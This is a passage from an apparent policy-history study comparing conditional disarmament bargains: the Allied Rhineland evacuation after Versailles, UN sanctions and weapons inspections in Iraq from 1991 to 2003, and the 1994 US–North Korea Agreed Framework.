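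Germany then waited about five months to learn exactly what it had to do. In late May, the Auckland Star's *Will Germany Disarm* (1925) reported that Britain and France had nearly agreed on a list of demands. They first wanted the Reparation Commission to confirm that Germany was keeping up its payments under the Dawes Plan, the 1924 rescheduling of reparations. Another cable report, *German Disarmament*, says that the commission confirmed this and the Allies attached its finding to their note. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the note was dated 2 June (Hansard, 1925), but it is usually known by the date the ambassadors delivered it in Berlin, 4 June.

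The note listed thirteen defaults. According to *Disarmament*, the Allies demanded that Germany cut its police from 180,000 to 150,000 and remove their military character. Other demands concerned the high command and the destruction or conversion of certain factories. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From May 7 to June 7* mentions a belief that Germany could finish by September and that the Allies could then leave. The Spectator complained in *The Allies have at last sent their Note to Germany* that the note contained hardly anything new and that the Allies could have saved everyone trouble by sending it long before.

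The complaint was fair, but the note did improve Germany's position, because it replaced "faithfully carried out" with a list of measures that Germany could finish. On 28 July, according to Hansard, a British minister told the House of Commons that evacuation would follow as soon as Germany had completed those measures.

Germany had proposed a security treaty for western Europe to address France's underlying fear, and diplomats initialled the resulting treaty at Locarno, Switzerland, on 16 October 1925. In it, Germany, France and Belgium recognized their shared borders and agreed not to change them by force. Germany also gave way on the main military demands. TIME's *GERMANY* reported that Germany would curb Seeckt's authority, put its militarized police into ordinary uniforms and stop "athletic societies" from giving military training.

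On 14 November the Conference of Ambassadors found the conditions for evacuation satisfied. Troops began to leave on 1 December, the day governments signed the Locarno treaties, and the last of them left Cologne at midnight on 31 January 1926, a little over a year late. Politics in Berlin had influenced the date. The Reichstag, the German parliament, was about to debate Locarno, and nationalists were taunting the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, for having "swallowed" promises the Allies would not keep. Both governments wanted to show that he had been right.

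Germany made real concessions but did not complete its disarmament. More than a hundred questions about German disarmament were open in June 1925, and some were still unresolved at the end of 1926. The Ambassadors had accepted partial compliance together with a security treaty that Article 429 did not require.

### What "faithfully carried out" required

Germany admitted that it had not carried out every term but argued that the defaults were too small to justify continued foreign supervision. France treated each default as significant. Britain thought most of them unimportant but joined France in refusing to leave. The treaty's text could support either side, because carrying it out "faithfully" could mean to the letter or in good faith. On the strict reading, a single cache of rifles could delay evacuation, and there were many rifles in Germany. On the looser reading, only the governments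 whose troops would have to leave were in a position to decide which defaults were serious, a weakness the Gaza plan of 2025 shares.

The governments also disagreed about whether reparations counted as a condition for evacuation. Article 429 referred to "the conditions of the present Treaty", which the Allies took in 1925 to include payments as well as disarmament. The dispute sharpened in 1928, when Germany wanted the remaining troops to leave early under Article 431. *Besetzung der Rheinlande* (1929), a collection of documents in a German law journal, reprints the British side of the argument.

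Chamberlain told the Commons that Article 429 required Germany only to keep up with its current obligations, while Article 431 required it to have completed all of them, which meant paying off the whole reparations debt. Lord Hailsham, the Lord Chancellor, compared Germany to a borrower who gives his banker an IOU and then claims to have repaid the loan. In *Besetzung der Rheinlande* (1929), he also answers the objection that nobody in 1919 could have expected Germany to pay everything within fifteen years, so that on this reading the promise of early withdrawal was worthless. He replied that France had paid off its own debt to Prussia early after the Franco-Prussian War, and that Germany could have raised the money by selling bonds. His best evidence was a German complaint of May 1919 that Germany could not pay quickly enough to benefit from Article 431, so the Germans had evidently read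 the clause the same way Britain later did.

France also rejected the German claim. Germany's defenders in Parliament pointed to a declaration that Wilson, Clemenceau and Lloyd George had signed in June 1919. It offered an earlier end to the occupation if Germany gave proof of goodwill and satisfactory guarantees that it would meet its obligations. Chamberlain dismissed this as a statement of intent among three governments, to which Germany was not a party. Although he denied that Germany had a right to early evacuation, he said Britain would welcome it whatever the law was.

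The treaty's text supports counting the five years from a fixed date, even if Germany was in default. Article 428 counts the occupation from 10 January 1920, the day the treaty came into force. In December 1924 the Ambassadors treated 10 January 1925 as the date they were postponing, and Chamberlain still gave 10 January 1935 as the end of the fifteen years. On this reading, a default could delay the withdrawal then due but did not move the others. One could instead argue that the treaty required five years of *faithful performance*, in which case the period would not have begun while Germany was in default, and all three withdrawals would have been delayed.

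### The inspectors leave, then the troops

Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926 and took a seat on its Council. That December, shortly before the Allies agreed to withdraw the control commission, the *Manchester Guardian* published evidence that the German army had been making aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the cooperation in the Reichstag, and Moscow confirmed it, but the Allies took no action.

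On 12 December the Allies and Germany signed a protocol that ended the commission's work on 31 January 1927. The Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* records that they had by then settled more than half of the hundred-odd questions of June 1925. They left fortifications and war material to further diplomacy, and reached an agreement on those on the day the inspectors departed. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French head of the Allied military committee, announced that Germany had fully met its obligation to disarm. TIME's *Momentous Transition* commented, "That is not true," but approved because Germany had disarmed far enough for France to be safe. Foch had certified full compliance but meant this lesser standard. American and Soviet negotiators later worked to a similar standard, but they wrote their treaties with it in mind.

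Responsibility now passed to the League under Article 213. Any member state could send information to the Council, which could order an investigation by experts of at least three nationalities with extensive rights of search. In 1925 the Council had asked Germany to confirm that it would cooperate, but Germany had not. The Council never ordered an investigation there. Its only case concerned Hungary, which was under a similar treaty. In 1928 Austrian customs officers at the Hungarian border seized five railway wagons of machine-gun parts labelled "machine parts". The Council could not establish where they were going and passed a resolution of regret. In Germany, military research sped up once the inspectors had gone, and Krupp moved its secret design bureau back to Essen.

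The occupation ended through a financial bargain that did not require anyone to certify German disarmament. In August 1929, at a conference in The Hague on a new reparations settlement called the Young Plan, Britain, France and Belgium agreed to begin leaving in September. France would leave the last zone after the French and German parliaments had ratified the plan and it had taken effect, and in any case by the end of June 1930. A parliamentary vote is about as clear a trigger as negotiators can find, and the evacuation finished on schedule.

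| Zone | Due under Article 429 | Evacuated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 10 January 1925 | 31 January 1926 | About a year late |
| Coblenz | 10 January 1930 | 14 December 1929 | Four weeks early |
| Mainz | 10 January 1935 | 30 June 1930 | Four and a half years early |

Germany had gained almost nothing on the second zone, which was about to fall due anyway. What it won at The Hague was Mainz.

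Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933 and at first rearmed in secret. In March 1935 he brought back conscription. The League's Council condemned this and took no further action. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of Britain's, well beyond the Versailles limits. On 7 March 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, which both Versailles and Locarno required Germany to keep demilitarized. France was prepared to act only if Britain joined in, and Britain suggested leaving the matter to the League. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree a French or British attack would have succeeded quickly. But the French greatly overestimated German strength, and their last inspectors had left Germany nine years earlier.

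### Whether the Allies let go too early

On one view, the Allies gave up their leverage while Germany was still failing to meet its disarmament obligations. Germany had complied fastest when the Allies threatened to occupy more territory, in 1920 and 1921, and their refusal to leave Cologne led to further concessions in 1925. The League could not monitor Germany after the inspectors left, and no troops remained in the Rhineland to enforce the terms once the occupation ended.

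The dates weaken this argument. Even if the Allies had held Mainz for the full fifteen years, the occupation would have ended in January 1935, two months before Hitler announced conscription. They could have invoked the last paragraph of Article 429 to stay longer, but that would have required a shared resolve that Britain and France had rarely shown since 1921. The case for staying is stronger for 1933 and 1934, when French troops at Mainz might have made secret rearmament riskier.

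The opposite view is that the occupation and the inspections discredited the German politicians who were willing to comply. Tanner thinks that the resentment they caused eventually outweighed any gain in security. He describes foreign officers in uniform, free to inspect anything at any time, as a continuing humiliation. Stresemann's trouble with the nationalists in 1925 and the refusal to cooperate in 1923 both fit this account. Even Koch and colleagues, who consider the threat of occupation the most effective sanction in the short term, accept that it may have added to hostility to the treaty later.

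Even Stresemann, who seemed willing to comply, knew of many of the violations and approved of them. Seeckt began evading the treaty in 1920, long before the Allies missed any deadline. The evacuation also did not keep moderate governments in power. Hitler took office less than three years after the last French soldier left, but the economy collapsed in between, so it is impossible to say what effect an earlier evacuation would have had.

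The Allied handling of January 1925 is the hardest part to defend. The Allies kept their troops in Cologne without telling Germany precisely what it had to do to get them out. This gave the nationalists a grievance and left the government without a definite list of steps to complete. Threats had worked in 1920 and 1921 when they came with definite demands, and the list the Allies handed over in June 1925 brought results within six months. If they had handed it over in 1924, they could have left on time or had a much clearer reason for staying.

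The Allies' later mistake was not asking in 1929 for a right to reoccupy the Rhineland if Germany rearmed. They already had that right if Germany stopped paying reparations. The additional right might not have helped, since they had the Locarno treaty and the stronger army in 1936 but didn't use either when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland.

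## Iraq 1991–2003: oil sanctions and the certification of disarmament

In 1991 the victors of another war made relief depend on disarmament, this time relief from sanctions rather than from occupation. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait stopped well short of Baghdad and left President Saddam Hussein in power. Its main hold on him was the trade embargo that the UN Security Council had imposed in August 1990, four days after he invaded Kuwait. The embargo cut off the oil exports that paid for most of Iraq's imports. The Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the ceasefire terms, maintained the embargo and specified what Iraq had to do to end it.

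Few of the diplomats involved seem to have expected the arrangement to last. Koch and colleagues cite Charles Duelfer, later the deputy head of the UN inspectors, who described an unspoken assumption in the Council that Saddam's government would soon collapse, but it lasted another twelve years.

### Two clauses with two tests

Paragraphs 8 to 13 of the resolution set out Iraq's obligations. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, every ballistic missile with a range above 150 km, and the related factories and laboratories. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand any weapons-usable nuclear material to the IAEA. Iraq had 15 days to submit a baseline declaration. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to propose a plan, and Iraq was to hand over or destroy its weapons within 45 days of the Council's approval. On that timetable, the main work could have ended by early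 July 1991. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam assumed that inspectors would make a few visits, certify that he had no banned weapons and leave.

Separate clauses set the terms for relief. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports would have "no further force or effect" once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed everything in paragraphs 8 to 13. The Council also had to approve a compensation programme for victims of the invasion, but Iraq itself had only to complete disarmament before it could sell oil freely.

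Paragraph 21 dealt with the ban on civilian goods going into Iraq. The Council would review the ban every 60 days in light of the "policies and practices" of the Iraqi government, including how it had carried out all the relevant resolutions. Besides disarmament, those resolutions covered missing Kuwaitis, stolen property, the border with Kuwait and support for terrorism. Iraq could therefore have disarmed completely, regained the right to sell its oil, and still been unable to spend the proceeds freely.

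The clauses also treated partial compliance differently. The Council could reduce the import ban gradually, but under paragraph 22 it could only lift the export ban in full, once Iraq had met every disarmament requirement. If Iraq had given up its nuclear programme and its missiles but not its anthrax, the entire export ban would have stayed in place.

The word "completed" was also hard to apply to paragraph 10, which required Iraq to promise never to acquire the banned weapons again and to accept monitoring with no end date. Iraq could never finish carrying out such a promise, so the export ban could end only if the Council treated Iraq's acceptance of monitoring as enough.

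Paragraph 22 at least specified who would decide whether Iraq had completed its disarmament, which Article 429 of the Versailles Treaty had not done for the first two withdrawals from the Rhineland. But a finding of completion needed nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, China or the Soviet Union (later Russia). Because the embargo had no expiry date, any one of these permanent members could keep it in place by blocking the finding. Lawyers later called this the "reverse veto". Favourable reports from inspectors might embarrass a government that did this, but paragraph 22 gave them no formal weight. A snapback provision, like the later one for Iran, might have made governments readier to risk a finding of completion.

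### Counting what Iraq had already destroyed

A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA for the nuclear programme. Inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere without notice, take samples and documents, and interview anyone.

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, listed 53 Scud-type missiles and some chemical weapons, and falsely denied any biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June a team under the American inspector David Kay, acting on US intelligence, took a roundabout route to a truck park and found lorries loaded with calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. The team photographed them until Iraqi guards fired into the air. Later that year Kay's team found plans for a nuclear weapon. Iraq trapped the team in a car park for several days, where it broadcast by satellite, before letting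 it leave with the documents.

For the other weapons, inspectors did much of their work by subtraction. They started with what Iraq had bought or made, then deducted what it had used in war, what bombing had destroyed and what it had scrapped. Anything left over might still exist. But the starting figures were poor. Koch and colleagues report that Iraqi records put the chemical munitions used against Iran in the 1980s at about 19,500 bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets. A 1% error in that count would make about a thousand used munitions appear unaccounted for, or hide about a thousand that might still exist.

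Iraq then made its weapons far harder to account for. During 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had left out of its declaration, mostly without keeping records. Inviting inspectors to watch would have meant admitting that the declaration was false. Iraq also hid or destroyed the records of its Scud propellant, because they would have revealed that it made its own oxidizer. UNSCOM therefore could not account for the propellant, and suspected that Iraq still had missiles to use it in.

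By January 1999 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 Scuds. It had destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and almost 700 tons of chemical agent. It also accepted, though without high confidence, that about 50,000 more munitions had been destroyed in the war or secretly by Iraq. It could not confirm how many biological weapons Iraq had made, or whether any remained. It also had unresolved questions about chemical weapons, including how much of the nerve agent VX Iraq had produced.

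The IAEA was much more satisfied. In February 1999 it reported a "technically coherent picture" of the nuclear programme and no sign that Iraq had made a meaningful amount of weapons-usable material, though it could not rule out hidden equipment. Iraq might have received some relief for this under a step-for-step exchange, but paragraph 22 had no provision for rewarding it.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection revealed

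By mid-1995 Iraq had reason to think it was making progress toward the lifting of oil sanctions. It had accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, after two years of resistance, and was pressing UNSCOM to report that disarmament was complete. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

When Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, the Iraqi government assumed that he would tell everything and hurried to tell it first, blaming him for the earlier lies. It handed over evidence that it had produced biological weapons. Only a month earlier, under questioning from UNSCOM, it had admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It also disclosed a "crash programme" of 1990–91 to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors obtained a large store of weapons documents that Iraq had hidden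 at a chicken farm near Baghdad.

Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed the weapons themselves. He was right on the main points, but his statement didn't become public until 2003, and the years he had spent organizing the deception gave reason to doubt him.

Iraq was now further from sanctions relief, even though it had told more of the truth than ever before. UNSCOM stepped up its inspections to find out what else was missing, a reasonable response to greater suspicion, as in the earlier example of the hidden missiles. But this gave Iraq a reason to regret each admission. In September 1997, Iraq submitted its fifth "full, final and complete" account of its biological programme.

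### An American condition outside the text

American officials meanwhile kept saying that Saddam Hussein had to leave power before Iraq got sanctions relief, a condition that was not in paragraph 22. In May 1991 Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, said that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. Later that month President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want to lift them while Saddam was in power.

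The Clinton administration gave Iraq little more reason to expect that disarming would end the sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said at Georgetown University that the United States disagreed with governments that would lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq also had to prove its peaceful intentions, and she thought Saddam's would never be peaceful. That November, after Iraq expelled American inspectors, Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time" or as long as Saddam did. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to support efforts to remove him.

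Albright's position had some basis in the resolution. The preamble mentions the need to be assured of Iraq's "peaceful intentions", and paragraph 21 let the Council consider the government's general conduct before lifting restrictions on imports. Neither passage supports applying her condition to oil exports, because paragraph 22 sets separate conditions for those, and Saddam's departure is not among them. But no clause obliged a permanent member to vote for a finding that Iraq had completed the required steps, so the United States could impose its condition in practice by using its veto.

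Critics of the policy argue that it removed Iraq's reason to comply. *The Hard Part* (Nephew 2018), a study of sanctions relief, makes the general point that sanctions become much less useful once the target thinks almost nothing will satisfy those who imposed them. A recording that probably dates from June 1996 is evidence that Iraq's leaders knew of the policy. In it, Saddam and his commanders discuss the United States' intention to continue the sanctions.

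The chronology counts against the critics, though. Iraq submitted its false declaration in April 1991, before Gates or Bush had spoken, so the concealment cannot have begun as a reaction to their statements. Iraq also destroyed most of its banned weapons after they had spoken. In the month of that recording, it gave the inspectors three new declarations, so it evidently still saw some point in trying to satisfy them.

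The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated the weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted to win sanctions relief by appearing to cooperate while preserving the ability to rebuild. He did have something to hide until 1995, and according to RFE/RL, the UN destroyed Iraq's last biological weapons plant, Al-Hakam, only in 1996. Koch and colleagues add other motives that had little to do with American policy, including the government's obsession with its own security and its wish to look dangerous to its neighbours.

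The critics' argument is stronger for the later years. After 1996 Iraq had few banned weapons left to give up, and its main remaining obligation was openness. That was risky for a ruler whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the government with the decisive vote had said that openness would gain him nothing. Saddam's better option was to persuade other countries to stop enforcing the embargo. *Finding the Truth*, Duelfer's account of the Survey Group's work, describes how oil ministry records revealed this strategy. Iraq allocated oil to individuals and countries that supported it, including recipients in France and Russia.

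Cooperation broke down at the end of 1998. Iraq had limited inspections in August, and it ended all cooperation on 31 October, the day Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act. It relented two weeks later under threat of bombing. In mid-December the IAEA reported that it had received the cooperation it needed, while UNSCOM reported new restrictions and no progress. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for 70 hours. As in the Ruhr in 1923, the use of force ended inspection, and nobody from UNSCOM returned.

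### The cost to civilians

Iraqi civilians suffered from the delay while the two sides argued over certification. The resolution exempted food and, with a UN committee's approval, other essential supplies, but Iraq had little money to buy them without selling oil. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount for humanitarian purposes, but Iraq refused the terms. In 1995 the Council offered the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which the revenue went into a UN escrow account. Iraq accepted the following year, after ordinary people's living standards had collapsed.

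Estimates of how many children died are disputed. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey of the areas under government control, where most Iraqis lived. It estimated that deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. The figure became the best-known argument against the embargo. But surveys conducted after the government that had helped with the fieldwork fell in 2003 found no comparable rise. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 that Saddam's government had rigged the 1999 results.

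The half-million figure is therefore unreliable. But the hardship was real, and it weakened the coalition behind the sanctions. By December 1999 the French ambassador was telling the Council that it could not abandon its responsibility in the face of a humanitarian disaster.

### Resolution 1284: suspension for 120 days at a time

On 17 December 1999, a year after the bombing, the Council adopted Resolution 1284 by eleven votes to none, with France, Russia, China and Malaysia abstaining. The full text and the debate are in the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). The resolution replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and put an intermediate stage between full sanctions and none:

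1. Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would each submit a work programme with the "key remaining disarmament tasks". Each task had to be "clearly defined and precise".
2. The inspectors would report when their monitoring system was fully operational.
3. Iraq would then have to cooperate "in all respects" for 120 days.
4. If both inspectorates confirmed that it had, the Council intended to suspend the bans on exports and civilian imports for 120 days, and could renew the suspension.

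This improved on Resolution 687 in several ways. Iraq could obtain relief well before anyone certified that it had disarmed completely. It would get a list of tasks, something Germany had not received until June 1925, and the inspectors would assess its *progress* on them. The Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said that "progress" had replaced "full" during the negotiations. The resolution also shifted the emphasis from accounting for old weapons to watching for new ones, which inspectors are better able to do. Suspension made relief safer to grant, because the sanctions would return on the fifth working day after either inspectorate reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise.

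That last rule resembled the later snapback mechanism. But the veto worked against Iraq at every stage, because sanctions would continue or resume if the Council deadlocked.

| Decision | Result if the Council could not agree |
|---|---|
| First suspension | Sanctions would stay |
| Renewal after each 120 days | Sanctions would return |
| Response to a negative report | Sanctions would return after five working days |
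| Permanent lifting under Resolution 687 | Sanctions would stay |

The standard also remained vague. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted that the Council had left the meaning of both "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion. France took the text to mean that progress would bring suspension of sanctions, and that completing the work programme would end them permanently. Under the stricter reading in a summary published by the Acronym Institute, Iraq had to *fulfil* the key tasks before the Council would consider suspension. The American ambassador told the Council only that it "could decide" to suspend sanctions if Iraq met its key obligations. China's ambassador wanted a positive report to trigger suspension automatically, and asked why Iraq would cooperate if it saw no prospect of relief.

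Iraq rejected the resolution before the Council voted. In the debate, the Dutch ambassador said that Iraqi statements gave no hint that Iraq would cooperate unless sanctions were lifted unconditionally. Iraq had clear reasons to object. It would have to readmit inspectors first, after reports that the United States had used UNSCOM for espionage, in return for relief that one government could refuse or end every four months. The Council had also not yet settled the financial controls for a suspension, so Iraq could not tell how much the relief would be worth.

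Iraq also had less need of a deal than before. The same resolution removed the ceiling on oil sales under Oil-for-Food, whether or not Iraq let the inspectors in. This helped civilians, but it left the Council with less to offer in return for Iraq's cooperation. According to The Independent, the sanctions were gradually eroding by 2000 and Saddam looked like a winner. He could reasonably expect to get most of the relief by waiting.

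The attacks of 11 September 2001 ruined that plan. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002 because it feared an invasion, almost three years after the Council had offered to suspend sanctions in exchange for letting them in. Iraq gave them another declaration of about 12,000 pages. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, reported some undeclared chemical rockets and major unanswered questions about VX and anthrax. The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The Council lifted the civilian sanctions in May, after the invasion had removed the government whose compliance they were meant to secure.

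### What the Iraq Survey Group could not rule out

The Survey Group then searched Iraq with advantages that no UN inspector had had. Duelfer, who took charge of the investigation in January 2004, says it had about 1,600 staff, including support workers, and a list of more than 500 suspect sites. The group also had thousands of boxes of captured documents and interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. An FBI agent talked to Saddam for several hours a day over several months.

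The Iraq Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles. TCA Reference Desk's *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* (2004) reprints the group's key findings of September 2004. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them, which it attributed to Saddam's desire to end sanctions. Iraq had also abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991. It appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons too, but the group lacked the evidence to document that it had destroyed them all.

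Even then, Duelfer told the Senate that his team could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, though he judged that none existed. Old chemical shells continued to turn up for years. *Some long-term effects of UNSCOM* (2021), a former inspector's account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concludes that UNSCOM was right to call Iraq's chemical declarations incomplete, but that the errors could be judged militarily insignificant.

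UNSCOM could not have proved that nothing remained, since even an occupying power with the former ruler in custody could not. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 687 covered *all* chemical weapons, so under a literal reading, one forgotten shell was enough to keep Iraq's oil off the market. The Council could have certified completion only by accepting less than the text required, as Marshal Foch did for Germany in 1927.

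An agreed threshold, such as the US–Soviet standard of military significance, would have helped, together with monitoring to catch new production. The main objection to lifting sanctions on those terms comes from the Survey Group's own report, whose chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the capability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. This finding is less certain than the absence of stockpiles. It depends heavily on interviews with prisoners, partly because the government was careful to avoid written records, as PBS (2004) reported.

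If Saddam did intend to rebuild his weapons programs after sanctions ended, he would have had to do so in view of the monitors, who were supposed to stay, or expel them. Either would have been a clear warning. But reimposing the embargo would have required a new Security Council vote, and in 1999 three of the five permanent members abstained on Resolution 1284.

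## North Korea 1994–2019: from a reactor schedule to action for action

The victors of two wars imposed disarmament on Germany and Iraq, but the United States had to bargain with North Korea for it. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, North Korea would stop producing plutonium for bombs and eventually dismantle the plants that made it. In return it would get fuel oil and two modern nuclear power reactors. The reward was mostly energy, although both sides also promised to reduce trade barriers within three months.

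The crisis that led to the agreement began with a baseline declaration. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA until 1992. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had only once *reprocessed* fuel, which means chemically separating plutonium from used fuel rods. *Presentations by David Albright* describes how the IAEA tested this claim by analysing samples. The mix of plutonium isotopes differed between two waste tanks, and by early 1993 the agency was convinced that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

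The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor without setting aside the fuel rods that inspectors wanted to measure. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, warned that the agency might be unable to tell whether North Korea had diverted plutonium (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later said at an April 2002 briefing that the United States and North Korea had been "on the road to war" (Arms Control Today, *Progress and Challenges in Denuclearizing North Korea*).

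### A timetable tied to construction

*Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), which the IAEA circulated, gives dates for the first steps but ties the later ones to progress on the reactors. The United States, Japan and South Korea founded a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the reactors. A White House fact sheet in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) adds detail about the final stages.

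| Stage | North Korea's step | American or KEDO step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freeze five nuclear facilities and let the IAEA monitor them | Begin fuel oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year | Both sides acted |
| Supply contract signed | Accept routine inspections at facilities outside the freeze | Commit to two reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Both sides acted |
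| "Significant portion" of the reactors built | Comply fully with IAEA safeguards, including on past plutonium | Withhold key nuclear components until it does | Never reached |
| Key components start to arrive | Send spent fuel abroad | Deliver the components | Never reached |
| First reactor finished | Begin dismantling the frozen facilities | Stop supplying fuel oil | Never reached |
| Second reactor finished | Finish dismantling them | None | Never reached |

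The freeze benefited the United States from the first month. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, North Korea's small working reactor could make about 7 kg of plutonium a year. Two larger reactors under construction would have added about 200 kg a year, enough for some 50 bombs. The replacements, light-water reactors, produce plutonium that is harder to use in weapons.

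A partly built reactor is useless, and the negotiators used this as leverage. KEDO could build for years while withholding the parts needed to make the plant work. US officials argued that if North Korea then refused to let inspectors investigate its past nuclear activities, it would be left with "empty shells". North Korea kept leverage too, because it still had about 50,000 kg of spent fuel, which GAO estimated to contain about 25 kg of plutonium, and it would not have to dismantle anything until the first reactor was complete.

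The trigger for full inspections was fairly specific. The 1995 supply contract defined a "significant portion" as the completion of the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings, before the major reactor systems were installed. "Key nuclear components" were items on an existing international export-control list. Observers at the site could have seen whether KEDO had reached this stage, but the date was unpredictable because the United States had not wanted to commit itself to a delivery schedule.

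The agreement was also not legally binding. The State Department wanted to be free to respond to North Korean behaviour, and the text had no procedure for settling disputes. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the interim fuel. That was a political promise, and his successor would have to decide whether to keep it.

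### Why inspection of the past had to wait

American officials wanted to settle the question of past plutonium first, but North Korea would not agree. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) reports that North Korea saw the delay as leverage to make the United States deliver. Gallucci recalls that his North Korean counterpart, Kang Sok Ju, called inspection an act of "transparency" that would reward the United States for building the first part of the project. When Gallucci suggested that North Korea could start early as a sign of goodwill, Kang in effect replied that inspection would happen once the first part was complete.

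Critics in the United States argued that this rewarded North Korea for breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let it renegotiate duties that other members had to meet immediately. Officials replied that North Korea had also accepted duties that the treaty did not impose, including a ban on reprocessing. If it backed out early, it would have gained only some oil and technical help, and its plutonium programme would have made no progress in the meantime.

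That defence is persuasive about the balance of leverage, but it does not account for the deteriorating evidence. Inspectors could measure the total plutonium in the spent fuel at any time. To work out how long each rod had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load of fuel, they also needed to measure short-lived fission products. As these decayed, each year of delay made the measurements less accurate and more expensive, and eventually inspectors would have to cut up corroded rods to get an answer.

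The two sides then disagreed about the stage at which evidence had to be preserved. The IAEA wanted to install instruments on the liquid waste tanks at the reprocessing plant, because pumping out or diluting the waste would destroy a record of past production. North Korea replied that the tanks concerned its 1992 declaration, which it did not have to settle until KEDO had built a significant portion of the reactors. The State Department told its delegates that "full cooperation" with the freeze included preserving information "by definition". GAO found no such definition in the Agreed Framework or the contracts that followed it, and officials conceded that the duty was only implicit. The IAEA (1999) still reported no progress.

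The 1994 agreement could have included a clause requiring North Korea to let inspectors seal the tanks and measure the rods immediately, while leaving the analysis and any accusation until later. North Korea might have refused that too, because it feared the measurements themselves, but the Americans would have learned of the refusal before paying for anything.

The freeze itself held. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, and used seals, cameras and short-notice visits to confirm that the five facilities were idle. North Korea ran some of the reprocessing equipment for a short time each month and told the IAEA that this kept the machinery in working order in case the agreement collapsed.

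### Construction delays and the 2002 collapse

KEDO broke ground in August 1997, almost three years after the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* calls the accord a "sequentially staged process" and reports that KEDO and North Korea had negotiated five of the fourteen protocols the supply contract required. Political crises caused further interruptions. In 1994 people had expected full inspections to begin in about five years, but by 2000 Albright put the date at 2004.

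By April 2002, according to KEDO's Marc Vogelaar, the site had a harbour, roads and a village for the workers, and KEDO had removed a mountain to reach solid bedrock. It had spent $750 million on the project and another $350 million on fuel oil. But it did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until that August, a year before the target date for completion.

By then, the Bush administration wanted inspections to begin early. Its officials expected the IAEA's work to take three or four years, so if inspectors waited until the buildings were finished, construction would have to stop while they worked. Some analysts called North Korea's refusal to start an "anticipatory breach", meaning that it was already certain to miss a future obligation. In the spring of 2002 the administration declined to certify to Congress that North Korea was complying, but waived the requirement so that the programme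 could continue. NTI, a Washington research group, notes that North Korea was reluctant to admit inspectors after President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil", and that it doubted the United States would finish the reactors.

Gallucci rejected the charge of breach. He was defending his own agreement, but the text supports him. It required North Korea to comply before the key components arrived and did not forbid a pause while the IAEA finished its work. The negotiators' mistake was failing to work out how long inspection would take, which Gallucci admitted he had not known. As a result, the timetable probably contained a gap of several years in which North Korea would have opened its records and KEDO would have built very little.

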